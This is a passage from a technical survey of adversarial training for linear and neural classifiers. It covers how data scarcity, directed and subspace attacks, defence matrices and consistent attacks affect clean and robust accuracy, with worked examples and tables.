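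In one example, the classes are round with variance 1 and a mean of length 2 in 100 dimensions, the attack has an ℓ2 radius of 1, and the learner has 1,000 examples. The attack lowers the signal-to-noise ratio from 4 to 2. If the learner knows the covariance, its weights are proportional to the sample mean with or without the attack, so robust training changes nothing. But estimation error in the weights adds 0.13 percentage points to the clean error and 0.60 to the robust error. The robust increase is larger by a factor of $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, so reducing it to the clean level would take about 4.5 times as many examples.

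A learner can also converge to the wrong rule. One of their simulations has 50 dimensions, unit variances, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, and a mean of 1.1 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in the rest. The best robust rule uses only the first coordinate and has a robust error of 15.9%. The simple average that Schmidt and colleagues use converges to the best clean rule, so its robust error settles at 19.9% however much data it gets. With a known covariance, Dan and colleagues' classifier has an excess risk of about $3/n$, or 0.3 percentage points at 1,000 examples. Its clean error tends to 13.6%, against 9.6% for the best clean rule, so it loses four percentage points of clean accuracy even with unlimited data.

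### Fitting every attacked training example

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi derive exact predictions instead of bounds. They let $n$ and $d$ grow together while $n/d$ stays fixed, and calculate the accuracy of an adversarially trained linear classifier in that limit. Simulations with only 400 dimensions matched the predicted curves almost exactly.

The behaviour depends on whether the training set is robustly separable, meaning that some linear classifier labels every training example correctly under every allowed attack. For round classes with variance 1 and an ℓ2 attack, a large training set is almost certainly robustly separable if $n/d$ is below the following threshold, and almost certainly not if it is above:

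$$\max_{0\le a<1}\;\frac{1-a^2}{\mathbb{E}\big[(\varepsilon-a\|\mu\|+g)_+^2\big]}$$

This rearranges their formula. Here $a$ is the cosine of the angle between the weights and $\mu$, $g$ is a standard normal variable, and the subscript $+$ replaces negative values by zero. For a mean of length 1, the thresholds are as follows.

| ℓ2 radius | Largest separable $n/d$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.70 |
| 0.33 | 2.0 |
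| 0.5 | 1.51 |
| 1 | 0.72 |

At a radius of 1, no classifier beats guessing on new inputs. A learner with fewer than 0.72 examples per dimension can still fit all its attacked training examples, purely by exploiting their noise. Perfect robust accuracy on the training set is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Schmidt and colleagues found a smaller gap between training and test accuracy on CIFAR-10, where a network fully fitted the attacked training images but labelled only 47% of attacked test images correctly.

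As long as the data are robustly separable, training against an ℓ2 attack doesn't change clean accuracy. Gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest worst-case margin. For weights of length 1, the attack subtracts the same $\varepsilon$ from every margin, so the best direction is the same with or without the attack.

Beyond the threshold, clean accuracy rises with the training radius. With two examples per dimension and a mean of length 1, it stays at 72% up to a radius of 0.33. Under logistic loss, it then climbs towards 79% as the radius approaches 1.22, where training sets every weight to zero. Just below that radius, the weights are nearly proportional to the average of $y_ix_i$, which for round classes is a better estimate than ordinary training finds. In this case adversarial training is useful regularisation. Robust accuracy, measured at the training radius, falls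 throughout because the attack gets stronger.

The pattern is different for ℓ∞ attacks. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy while the data are robustly separable. Past the separability threshold, clean accuracy rises and then falls again at a radius that depends on $n/d$. This final fall is expected from the loss of accuracy seen with infinite data, since under a strong ℓ∞ attack the best rule gives no weight to features with small means.

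A similar threshold also appears in neural networks. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, trained image networks on different subsets of the data and split their clean test loss into variance, which measures how much predictions differ between training sets, and bias, the loss of the averaged prediction. As the radius grew, the variance rose and then fell, peaking near the radius at which the networks stopped fitting all the attacked training images. The bias kept rising and was the larger part of the loss. Networks trained on equally small datasets can share the same mistakes, which count as bias, so the bias may include more than the infinite-data cost.

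### When more data lowers clean accuracy

In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) argue that more training examples can make an adversarially trained model worse on clean inputs. They use two Gaussian classes with uncorrelated features, an ℓ∞ attacker, and the linear loss $-y\,w^\top x$, which is the negative of the margin. Because this loss has no lower limit, they keep each weight between $-W$ and $W$.

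The training problem splits into a separate problem for each feature. The learner maximises $w_ju_j-\varepsilon|w_j|$, where $u_j$ is the average of $y_ix_{ij}$ over the training set. If $|u_j|>\varepsilon$, the solution is $w_j=W\,\mathrm{sign}(u_j)$. Otherwise, it is $w_j=0$. The table gives the resulting average clean margin for one feature with mean 1, standard deviation 2 and $W=1$. The highest possible value is 1.

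| Examples | Ordinary training | Radius 0.9 | Radius 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 25 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

At a radius of 1.1, more data lowers the clean margin. The attacker can reverse this feature, so the best robust weight is zero. With few examples, noise often makes the feature look strong enough to survive the attack, and the learner keeps it by mistake. More data corrects the mistake. Robust performance improves, while clean performance falls towards that of the best robust rule, which loses some clean performance even with infinite data.

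At a radius of 0.9, the gap between adversarial and ordinary training widens from 0.21 at five examples to 0.39 at 25, then closes. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves this pattern for any radius below the mean and shows that for larger radii the gap grows towards a fixed limit.

Two of the published results don't follow from the problem as stated. Chen and colleagues give the limiting gap as $2d\mu_0$ for $d$ features with mean $\mu_0$ and $W=1$, but it should be $d\mu_0$. Their value corresponds to a weight of $-1$ on every feature, but the optimal weight in the training problem is zero. Min and colleagues report a "double descent" for radii just below the mean, in which the clean loss falls, rises and falls again as the number of examples grows. With the correct weights, the clean loss falls with every extra example whenever the radius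 is below the mean. The same sign error would produce the double descent.

Their broader claim still holds for strong attackers, and Min and colleagues also prove a version of it that counts mistakes, for a toy problem with a step-shaped boundary. But the linear loss is a special case. With the more common losses that Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi study, clean accuracy rose with $n/d$ in every case they plotted.

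### Attacks along the signal

In all these examples, adversarial training either helps against the attack it uses or does no harm. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) show in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* that when data is scarce, it can instead reduce accuracy against that attack, and that a very small attack set can be the cause.

In the data Clarysse and colleagues study, the first coordinate is $yr/2$, and the other $d-1$ are standard normal noise independent of the label. The attacker can change only the first coordinate, by at most $\varepsilon<r/2$, so its sign always matches the label. They call this one-dimensional subspace attack a directed attack because it is aimed at the signal. The classifier that uses only the first coordinate has zero clean and robust error, so the infinite-data cost is zero.

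With fewer examples than dimensions, the learner can separate the training set using noise alone. Let $\gamma$ be the largest margin it can get that way with noise weights of total length 1. If the whole weight vector has length 1, with $a$ on the signal and noise weights of length $b$, the worst-case training margin is

$$a\Big(\frac r2-\varepsilon_{\text{train}}\Big)+b\gamma$$

and the best choice makes $a$ and $b$ proportional to $r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ and $\gamma$. Training against the attack makes the signal look weaker, so the learner leans more on noise that happened to fit the training labels. On new inputs that noise is worthless. The robust error at radius $\varepsilon_{\text{test}}$ is

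$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{(r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{train}})(r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{test}})}{\gamma}\right)$$

which rises with the training radius, whatever the test radius. Setting $\varepsilon_{\text{test}}=0$ shows that clean error rises as well.

Clarysse and colleagues prove that $\gamma$ is close to $\sqrt{(d-1)/n}$, so the effect is strongest when there are few examples. The next table uses $d$ = 1,000, $r=12$, and a radius of 4.5 for both the test attack and adversarial training. The values of $\gamma$ come from the high-dimensional limit.

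| Examples | Robust error, ordinary training (%) | Robust error, adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 | 44 |
| 20 | 9.9 | 37 |
| 50 | 1.9 | 30 |
| 200 | below 0.001 | 13 |
| 500 | below 0.001 | 1.5 |

With 50 examples, a classifier trained against the exact attack it will face is about 16 times as likely to fail as one given ordinary training. The gap is smaller with five examples because ordinary training also does badly. Once $n$ exceeds about $2d$, noise alone can no longer separate the training labels. At any training radius below 6, the largest-margin classifier then uses only the signal, and both errors are zero.

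Training against a whole-input attack of the same radius would be safer. With 50 examples, the data are robustly separable at an ℓ2 radius of 4.5, so whole-input training leaves the direction of the weights unchanged, as in the round-class case. The error under the directed attack therefore stays at 1.9%. Whole-input training penalises weight on both noise and signal, whereas directed training penalises only weight on the signal. Directed training also raises the error under the whole-input attack from 27% to more than 99%. When data are limited, training against a smaller set of attacks can thus be worse for both clean and robust accuracy, even if the set contains only the attack that matters.

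The authors explain the effect by splitting robust error into clean error and susceptibility, the chance that an attack changes the classifier's answer. They argue that adversarial training lowers susceptibility, but not enough to make up for the rise in clean error. In the 50-example case, however, susceptibility also rises, from 1.9% to 30%, and starts to fall only at training radii above about 5.2. The explanation therefore holds in some settings, but the formula for robust error doesn't depend on it.

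The theorem also covers ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of the absolute changes, since the most damaging one applies the whole allowed change to the signal. For images, the nearest equivalents are visible changes to the object. Clarysse and colleagues darkened the bird in photographs from a version of the Waterbirds dataset, where the task is to tell water birds from land birds. With small training sets, adversarial training raised the robust error, even though ordinary training already gave a clean error below 10%. With larger ones, it lowered that error. They found the same reversal on CIFAR-10 with black masks of 2 by 2 pixels.

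### Inputs without labels

One reply to these results is that robust learning needs more inputs but not more labels. Dan and colleagues credit three papers from 2019 with showing that unlabelled data can supply the extra inputs in Gaussian models. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) take the model of Schmidt and colleagues with $\sigma\le d^{1/4}/32$ and prove that on the order of $\sqrt d$ unlabelled inputs close the gap between clean and robust learning.

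The learner first trains a classifier on a few labelled examples and uses it to label the unlabelled inputs. It then averages those inputs, each multiplied by its assigned label, and uses the result as the weights of a second classifier. This works because assigning labels requires only accuracy on clean inputs, and a classifier can be nearly perfect on those while failing under attack.

In the example with 100 million dimensions, a classifier trained on one labelled input mislabels 0.3% of the unlabelled inputs. These mistakes shrink the estimated mean by about half a percent and hardly change its direction. A direct calculation puts the robust error with one labelled and 200 unlabelled inputs at about one in a million, nearly as low as with 200 labelled inputs.

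The same trick would also work for directed training. With 50 labelled examples, ordinary training in the example above produces a classifier with practically no clean error. That classifier could label 2,500 further inputs without a mistake, and with that many examples the noise no longer separates the labels. Adversarial training would then find the perfect classifier. This follows from the formulas, not from a published experiment.

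The reply holds only if the unlabelled inputs come from the same distribution and the first classifier is already accurate. Unlabelled data also can't remove a loss of accuracy that remains with infinite data, because a learner that knows the distribution completely has nothing more to gain from them. The theorem of Wang and colleagues also fits their practical method only loosely. They replace the unlabelled inputs with altered copies of the labelled images, following the convention that a fair comparison adds no data. These copies aren't independent draws, so the theorem doesn't show that they supply the missing information. Wang and colleagues also note that their estimator is theoretically similar to an earlier one for unlabelled data.

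The evidence for neural networks is more direct. Yu and colleagues found that adding new unlabelled images or starting from a pre-trained network lowered the bias. Stopping training early lowered the variance but raised the bias slightly.

### Learning one example at a time

The exact results so far describe the model at the end of training, while *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) describes how it changes during training. The paper studies stochastic gradient descent that attacks each new example, takes one step, and never uses the example again, so the number of steps equals the number of examples. As the dimension grows, the randomness averages out, and the robust loss follows a curve given by a system of differential equations. The theory allows two Gaussian classes with different covariances, provided they share the same eigenvectors.

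The clearest results are for least squares, where the learner predicts a number from inputs in a single Gaussian class. An ℓ2 attack raises the size of every prediction error $e$ by $\varepsilon\|w\|$. Let $s$ be the root-mean-square error on clean inputs. If the errors are Gaussian, the average loss under attack is

$$s^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon\,s\,\|w\|+\varepsilon^2\|w\|^2$$

The gradient shows that adversarial training multiplies the ordinary learning rate by $1+\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\varepsilon\|w\|/s$ and adds a penalty of strength $\varepsilon^2+\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\varepsilon s/\|w\|$ on large weights. Both depend on the ratio $\|w\|/s$, which Sabelli identifies as the quantity that governs the dynamics. As the fit improves and $s$ shrinks, the effective learning rate rises and the penalty weakens.

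This makes the learning rate harder to choose. In ordinary least squares without label noise, a small enough constant rate brings the weights steadily closer to the solution, because every example's error is zero there. Under attack, the errors aren't all zero at the best weights, so individual examples keep pushing the weights away. Sabelli proves that no constant rate guarantees steady progress towards the minimiser of the robust loss. If the weights do settle, they solve an ordinary least-squares problem with a fixed penalty on large weights. As the learning rate goes to zero, this solution agrees with earlier results for the robust optimum. A larger rate can therefore lead to different weights even with unlimited examples, adding a loss caused by neither the distribution nor a shortage of data.

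## Choosing which directions to defend

The training considered so far protects a direction either fully or not at all. Tanner and colleagues let the attacker and the defender each give any weight to each direction, and their weights can differ. A defender with a fixed budget can then choose how to divide it among directions.

### A linear teacher

The inputs follow a single Gaussian distribution, $x\sim N(0,\Sigma_x)$. The label $y$ is the sign of the sum of $\theta_0^\top x$ and Gaussian noise, where $\theta_0$ is a fixed weight vector called the teacher. The student is a linear classifier with weights $\theta$, learned from $n$ labelled examples. Unlike in the two-Gaussian model, inputs are most common at the boundary where the label changes, so even a weak attack can push many of them across it. Without label noise, the lowest possible clean error is zero.

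The attacker can use any $\delta$ with $\delta^\top\Sigma_\upsilon^{-1}\delta\le\varepsilon_g^2$. Directions in which the attack matrix $\Sigma_\upsilon$ has a large eigenvalue are cheap to move along. The identity matrix gives the whole-input ℓ2 attack, and eigenvalues close to zero outside a subspace give nearly a subspace attack. (The theory needs them to be strictly positive.) Training uses its own radius $\varepsilon_t$ and a defence matrix $\Sigma_\delta$, and minimises

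$$\sum_{i=1}^n g\!\left(\frac{y_i\theta^\top x_i-\varepsilon_t\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma_\delta\theta}}{\sqrt d}\right)+\frac\lambda2\|\theta\|^2$$

where $g$ is a convex decreasing loss such as the logistic. The square root is the amount by which the imagined attacker can cut the margin, and for a projection matrix it reduces to the $\|P\theta\|$ of the earlier subspace formula.

In the block feature model, the coordinates fall into a few groups. All coordinates in a block share the same variance $\psi$, the same typical squared teacher weight $t$, the same exposure to attack $\Upsilon$ and the same protection $\Delta$. (One sentence in the paper swaps the meanings of $\Upsilon$ and $\Delta$, but the formulas use them as here.) A block's usefulness is the average of $y$ times the block's contribution to the teacher's score. Its robustness is what remains of that average after the worst attack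 on the block. For all the features together,

$$\mathcal U=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,\mathbb E[y\,\theta_0^\top x],\qquad \mathcal R=\mathcal U-\varepsilon_g\sqrt{\frac{\theta_0^\top\Sigma_\upsilon\theta_0}{d}}$$

Consider an example with two uncorrelated features of variances 1 and 0.04, a noiseless teacher with score $x_1+5x_2$, and a whole-input attack of radius 0.2. We omit the factors of $\sqrt d$ because there are only two features. Both terms of the score have standard deviation 1, so both features have usefulness 0.56. The attacker can change $x_1$ by up to 0.2 and $5x_2$ by up to 1, so the first feature has robustness 0.36 and the second has −0.44.

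### Eight numbers instead of a simulation

The main theorem of Tanner and colleagues gives the student's clean and boundary errors exactly in the limit where $n$ and $d$ grow with $n/d$ fixed. Instead of training on huge random datasets, one solves eight equations for eight numbers. Simulations with 1,000 dimensions already match the predictions well. Three of them, $m$, $q$ and $P$, have a direct meaning, and so does a further quantity, $A$, which is calculated from the solution:

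- $m=\theta_0^\top\Sigma_x\theta/d$ measures how well the student's score tracks the teacher's.
- $q=\theta^\top\Sigma_x\theta/d$ is the variance of the student's score.
- $A=\theta^\top\Sigma_\upsilon\theta/d$ measures how much of the student's weight the real attacker can exploit. It plays no part in training.
- $P=\theta^\top\Sigma_\delta\theta/d$ measures the same thing for the attacker imagined in training. (It is a number here, not a projection.)

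Let $c$ be the correlation between the student's score and the noisy teacher score that sets the label, which is $m/\sqrt q$ divided by the standard deviation of that noisy score. Let $u=\sqrt{A/q}$, so that the attacker can shift the student's score by $\varepsilon_gu$ standard deviations. The two errors are then

$$\text{clean error}=\frac{\arccos c}{\pi},\qquad \text{boundary error}=2\int_0^{\varepsilon_gu}\varphi(\nu)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{c\,\nu}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}\right)d\nu$$

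with $\varphi$ the standard normal density. A higher $c$ lowers the clean error but raises the boundary error if $u$ stays the same, because more of the inputs near the boundary now start out correctly labelled and have something to lose.

### With one kind of feature, the defence stops mattering

If all features belong to one block, training with any radius gives the same clean and robust error once data are plentiful. Tanner and colleagues prove that the differences are at most of order $d/n$. Both errors level off as data accumulate, and the robust error levels off above zero whenever there is label noise or an attack.

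The formulas in their appendix show why. With unlimited data and a negligible penalty $\lambda$, the student's weights are proportional to

$$(\Sigma_x+s\Sigma_\delta)^{-1}\Sigma_x\theta_0$$

where $s\ge0$ grows with the training radius. This has the same form as the best robust rule for two Gaussian classes, with $\Sigma_x\theta_0$ in place of $\mu$. In a single block, both matrices are multiples of the identity, so the student points along $\theta_0$ whatever $s$ is, as long as the radius isn't so large that training sets every weight to zero.

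The formula also covers a case with many kinds of feature. If the defender protects each direction in proportion to its variance, $\Sigma_\delta$ is a multiple of $\Sigma_x$ and the defence again has no effect on the labels.

This result applies only when data is plentiful. At small $n/d$ the training radius still matters, and it isn't interchangeable with ordinary weight decay. When Tanner and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ for the lowest clean error, that error still depended on $\varepsilon_t$. For small radii, they approximate adversarial training by ordinary training with two added penalties, one proportional to $\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma_\delta\theta}$ and the other to its square.

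### With two kinds, it matters where the protection goes

The example with variances 1 and 0.04 is a small version of the two-block case. In the table, the defender divides a fixed amount of protection between the features, and $s=0.02$ in every row. (Holding the training radius fixed instead would change $s$ slightly between rows.) The errors, in per cent, are for unlimited data and whole-input attacks.

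| Protection (Δ₁, Δ₂) | Second weight ÷ first | Clean error | Robust error, radius 0.05 | Robust error, radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 14.3 | 52.9 |
| First feature only (2, 0) | 5.2 | 0.6 | 14.6 | 53.7 |
| Uniform (1, 1) | 3.4 | 6.0 | 13.5 | 44.2 |
| Second feature only (0, 2) | 2.5 | 10.2 | 15.7 | 37.7 |

Concentrating all the protection on the less robust feature, instead of spreading it uniformly, raises the clean error from 6.0% to 10.2%. The boundary error falls from 7.5 to 5.5 points at the smaller attack radius and from 38.2 to 27.5 points at the larger. The total error therefore rises at the smaller radius and falls at the larger.

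Tanner and colleagues prove the general pattern for two blocks under a uniform attack. If the low-variance block already has at least as much protection relative to its variance as the other block, shifting a little more protection to it raises the clean error and lowers the boundary error. The second row of the table does not meet this condition, and a small shift from there lowers the clean error because it brings the ratio of the weights back towards 5.

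Suppose the shift lowers $c$ at rate $|c'|$ and $u$ at rate $|u'|$. The robust error falls when

$$\varepsilon_g|u'|\,\Phi(h)\;>\;\frac{|c'|}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}\,\varphi(h),\qquad h=\frac{c\,\varepsilon_gu}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}$$

The left side is the gain from exposing less weight to the attacker, and the right side is the loss from matching the teacher less closely. As $\varepsilon_g$ goes to zero, the gain disappears but the loss doesn't, so shifting protection to the weak block is a mistake if the real attack is small enough.

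This condition comes from the expansion in the paper's appendix, and the paper's plots support it. The printed proposition omits the two rates and gives the wrong direction for the shift, so it appears to imply that protecting the weak block always helps against small attacks.

### Orthogonal and aligned directions

Defending some directions does not reduce accuracy. If a direction $v$ is orthogonal to the teacher, then $v^\top\theta_0=0$, so $\theta_0$ still solves the weight formula with defence matrix $vv^\top$, whatever the covariance of the inputs. With unlimited data, the student puts no weight on such a direction even without the defence. The defence is useful when data are limited and the student has put some weight on the direction by chance.

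Suppose there are three independent features with variance 1, and the label is the sign of $x_1+x_2$. The third feature doesn't affect the label, but a student trained on too few examples gives it a weight of 0.5. The next table shows the errors, in per cent, under attacks that each change one feature by up to 0.5.

| Student's weights | Clean error | Attack on feature 3 | Attack on feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
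| (1, 1, 0.5), undefended | 10.8 | 18.7 | 28.4 |
| (1, 1, 0), feature 3 defended | 0 | 0 | 27.6 |
| (0.7, 1, 0), feature 1 also defended | 5.6 | 5.6 | 22.9 |
| (0.5, 1, 0), more strongly | 10.2 | 10.2 | 21.4 |
| (0, 1, 0), fully | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

Defending the third feature lowers both the clean error and the error under attack, because it removes a weight that only added error. The first feature carries half of the teacher's signal, so shrinking its weight raises the clean error from zero to 10.2% while lowering the error under the first-feature attack from 27.6% to 21.4%. Shrinking it further raises both errors.

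Tanner and colleagues found the same contrast in a model with 100 examples per dimension. When the attack concentrated on features orthogonal to the teacher on average, a large enough training radius removed essentially all the boundary error. When it concentrated on an aligned direction, the robust error was lowest at one particular radius, which a practitioner would have to find by cross-validation.

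Defending a direction aligned with $\theta_0$ creates a trade-off when that direction carries only part of the signal, as the first feature does. If the inputs are round and the defended direction is exactly parallel to $\theta_0$, unlimited data again give a student that points along $\theta_0$, because there is no other useful direction to shift weight to.

A defender also can't tell from a direction's variance whether defending it will reduce accuracy. In the two-dimensional Gaussian example from earlier sections, the ordinary weights are (1.5, 7.5), so the only direction that can be defended without losing accuracy is proportional to (5, −1), and neither principal component lies along it. Finding such directions requires a good estimate of the teacher, which a learner with little data lacks.

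### The case for uniform defence

Uniform protection is a good default, and Tanner and colleagues call it "an inherently effective defence mechanism". It treats all directions alike but mostly affects the vulnerable ones. In the two-feature example with $s=0.02$, it cuts the weight on the low-variance feature by a third and the weight on the other by 2%.

The argument for uniform defence is stronger when the attack is also uniform. Setting the derivative of the robust error to zero shows that, with unlimited data and unless the attack is very strong, training with $\Sigma_\delta=\Sigma_\upsilon$ at some radius gives the best linear rule against an attack matrix $\Sigma_\upsilon$. A defender who tunes the radius therefore can't do better by choosing another matrix. In the two-feature example, uniform defence with $s\approx0.043$ gives the same classifier as the row for defending only the second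 feature.

This weakens the case for confining training to the top principal components. Such training resembles the "first feature only" row, which protects the feature that least needs protection and leaves the student slightly worse on every measure in the table. Training on the weak directions alone makes more sense, but the defender has to identify them first, and a well-tuned uniform defence does at least as well against a whole-input attack. A subspace defence is the natural choice only if the attacker is confined to that subspace.

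Tanner and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the principal components of real images. On two classes of CIFAR-10, an undefended classifier had an error of 22.25% without an attack. Attacking only the components they had labelled robust raised the error to 22.3%, while attacking only the others raised it to 26.45%, as much as attacking all of them. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the error was 3.96% without an attack, 4.27% when only the robust components were attacked, 5.95% when only the non-robust ones were, and 6.35% when all of them were. Tanner and colleagues chose the cutoff between the two groups by hand to make the non-robust group account for most of the increase in error, so these results illustrate the idea more than they test it.

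Comparing the defences is a fairer test. On CIFAR-10, the clean error was 19.5% with uniform protection, 19.65% with protection inversely proportional to variance, and 22.1% with protection proportional to variance. The last figure is almost the same as with no defence, as the weight formula predicts. The other two defences improved clean accuracy, probably because the undefended classifier, with a training error of only 7.5%, was overfitting. On Fashion-MNIST, the three clean errors were within 0.04 points of each other. Neither experiment provides much evidence about the loss of accuracy that remains with unlimited data.

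### Attacks that leave the truth alone

All the robust errors above count an attack as successful even if it moves the input across the teacher's boundary. In the three-feature example, the student with weights (1, 1, 0) is a perfect copy of the teacher, yet it has an error of 27.6% under the first-feature attack, because the attack changes the teacher's answer on those inputs too.

In an appendix, Tanner and colleagues define a class-preserving error, for which the attacker cannot push an input across the teacher's boundary. With more data, the student approaches the teacher and this error falls below the ordinary robust error. *On the existence of consistent adversarial attacks in high-dimensional linear classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025) develops a theory around a stricter version. It calls an attack consistent if it changes the student's prediction but leaves the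 true probability of each label unchanged. For a linear teacher whose label probabilities vary smoothly with its score, this means $\theta_0^\top\delta=0$.

A consistent attack is therefore a subspace attack, in a subspace that contains every direction except one. For an ℓ2 radius $\varepsilon$, only the part of the student's weights orthogonal to the teacher, $\theta_\perp$, matters. Vilucchio and colleagues show that a consistent attack on the input $x$ exists exactly when

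$$\varepsilon\|\theta_\perp\|\ge|\theta^\top x|$$

The ordinary condition has $\|\theta\|$ in place of $\|\theta_\perp\|$. If $\alpha$ is the angle between the student and the teacher, the ratio of the two lengths is $\sin\alpha$, so the robust error against consistent attacks of radius $\varepsilon$ equals the ordinary robust error at radius $\varepsilon\sin\alpha$. (When labels have no noise, they keep the condition $\theta_0^\top\delta=0$, although it then rules out some attacks that would preserve the label. Their figures are lower bounds in that case.)

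This reverses the conclusion about some defences. If the attacker in the three-feature example has an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 over the whole input, the ordinary robust error is about 39% for the undefended student, 38% for the perfect copy and 39% for the student with weights (0.5, 1, 0). The consistent robust errors are 18.7%, zero and 17.7%, respectively. Defending the irrelevant feature still looks excellent. Defending the first feature now only does harm, because it turns the student's weights away from the teacher's and creates the component that a consistent attacker needs.

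More generally, the best defence against consistent attacks loses no clean accuracy. A student that points along $\theta_0$ has the lowest clean error, and no consistent attack can change its answers, so it also has the lowest consistent robust error, at any radius and for any covariance. The same holds for two Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, because the log-odds of the label are then a linear function of $x$. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the best whole-input defence lost 1.75 points of clean accuracy, and this loss would be unnecessary under the consistent definition. This follows from the existence condition, though the paper doesn't describe it as avoiding a loss of clean accuracy.

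The remaining error comes from estimation. With finite $n/d$, even the best possible estimator of a teacher with continuous weights is somewhat misaligned, so Vilucchio and colleagues describe consistent attacks as irreducible. Even a small misalignment can leave many inputs vulnerable. Suppose the inputs have 10,000 coordinates with variance 1 and the student's score has correlation 0.99 with the teacher's. The clean error is 4.5%, but a consistent attack of radius 2, about 2% of the length of a typical input, can change the prediction on 22% of inputs.

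For the same angle of misalignment, a student is more vulnerable when its stray weight is on low-variance directions than when it is on high-variance ones, because its score varies less and the same shift covers more standard deviations. This is another reason to prefer a defence that mainly shrinks low-variance weights, at least when those weights are mostly estimation error.

In the calculations for tuned adversarial training, the consistent robust error falls faster than the ordinary one as training examples are added. In a model where the learner sees $p$ noisy features of a hidden input and the attacker perturbs that hidden input, raising $p$ over the plotted range lowers the consistent robust error because clean accuracy improves. But the share of inputs that the learner labels correctly and a consistent attack can flip stays level or rises slightly. Both trends reverse when $p$ becomes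 extremely large.

The definition suits cases where the perturbation changes what the input shows. Where the original label stays correct, as with the reworded spam message, the ordinary robust error still applies, and lowering it still reduces clean accuracy.

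## Tests on neural networks

If the Gaussian results carry over to images, training against attacks along the leading principal components should lower clean accuracy less than whole-input training does, but give little protection in other directions. Whole-input training should inflate the low-variance directions most. Xiao and colleagues tested these predictions on image networks, using both generative models and principal components to confine the attacker. The two methods had quite different effects on clean accuracy.

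### Attacks through a generator

In the latent-space attack, PGD perturbed each image's code, and both the encoder and the generator received the correct label. On CIFAR-10, the encoder and generator were the two halves of a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images. Each code had 128 numbers, and the latent radius was 0.1. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Xiao and colleagues used the setup of Lin and colleagues (2020), with a stronger generator, StyleGAN, and a latent radius of 0.02. The whole-input attacks had ℓ∞ radii of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

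| Images | Trained against | Clean | Whole-input attack | Latent-space attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No attack | 91.80 | 5.39 | 3.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | Whole input | 80.72 | 50.18 | 8.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | Latent space | 78.93 | 3.21 | 26.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | Both | 79.21 | 49.77 | 28.54 |
| ImageNet | No attack | 74.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| ImageNet | Whole input | 73.31 | 38.88 | 7.23 |
| ImageNet | Latent space | 78.10 | 0.03 | 27.53 |
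| ImageNet | Both | 77.96 | 37.86 | 20.53 |

On CIFAR-10, latent training lowered clean accuracy by 12.9 points and whole-input training lowered it by 11.1. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes, latent training lowered it by 22.1 points and whole-input training by 16.4. On ImageNet, latent training raised clean accuracy by 3.4 points, while whole-input training lowered it by 1.4. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, clean accuracy was between 98.4% and 98.9% for all four kinds of training.

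The generators probably explain much of this. Xiao and colleagues report that their CIFAR-10 autoencoder blurred images after even a small change to the code, which is why they kept the radius at 0.1. The latent-trained network was therefore trained partly on blurred images and tested on sharp ones. Encoding and decoding also change the data in the Gaussian model, even without an attack. Training a network on decoded but unattacked images would show how much of the 12.9 points comes from the decoder alone.

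The ImageNet gain may not carry over to other setups either. Whole-input training lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points in this experiment, but by an average of 8.5 points in the 30 ImageNet networks that Bunzel compared at the same radius. The experiment's task or images may have been unusually easy.

The results matched the prediction about protection much better. Under the whole-input attack, latent-trained networks were even less accurate than undefended ones on CIFAR-10, MNIST (2.11% against 3.92%) and CIFAR-100 (1.21% against 7.31%). In the two-dimensional Gaussian example, training against the first axis also made the classifier more vulnerable to a whole-input attack. On ImageNet, testing with only a weak one-step attack would have missed the problem. The latent-trained network kept 21.7% accuracy under that attack, compared with 2.6% for the undefended network, but only 0.03% under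 PGD.

Joint training, which uses both kinds of attack, seems to offer a good trade-off. On CIFAR-10, compared with whole-input training, it lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points and whole-input robustness by 0.4 points, but raised accuracy under the latent-space attack by 20 points. On ImageNet, its clean accuracy was 4.7 points higher than that of whole-input training, and its robustness was only one point lower.

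### Where these figures stand among published networks

Whole-input training lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 11.1 points, a large loss by current standards. In Bunzel's comparison, networks published between 2018 and 2024 for the same attack radius lost an average of 7.6 points relative to a matched design. They averaged 87.5% clean accuracy and 53.4% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy was measured with AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that is harder to withstand than the ten-step PGD used for the table above. The most robust of these networks, a MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, reaches 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy.

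The ten most robust networks average 93.65% on clean images, six points above the average for the whole group. So across published networks, clean and robust accuracy tend to rise together, probably because larger networks and better training improve both. This is consistent with the trade-off, which is the clean accuracy a robust network loses relative to an ordinary network of the same design. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with a non-robust one, has the highest clean accuracy in the group, at 95.2%.

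### Attacks along principal components

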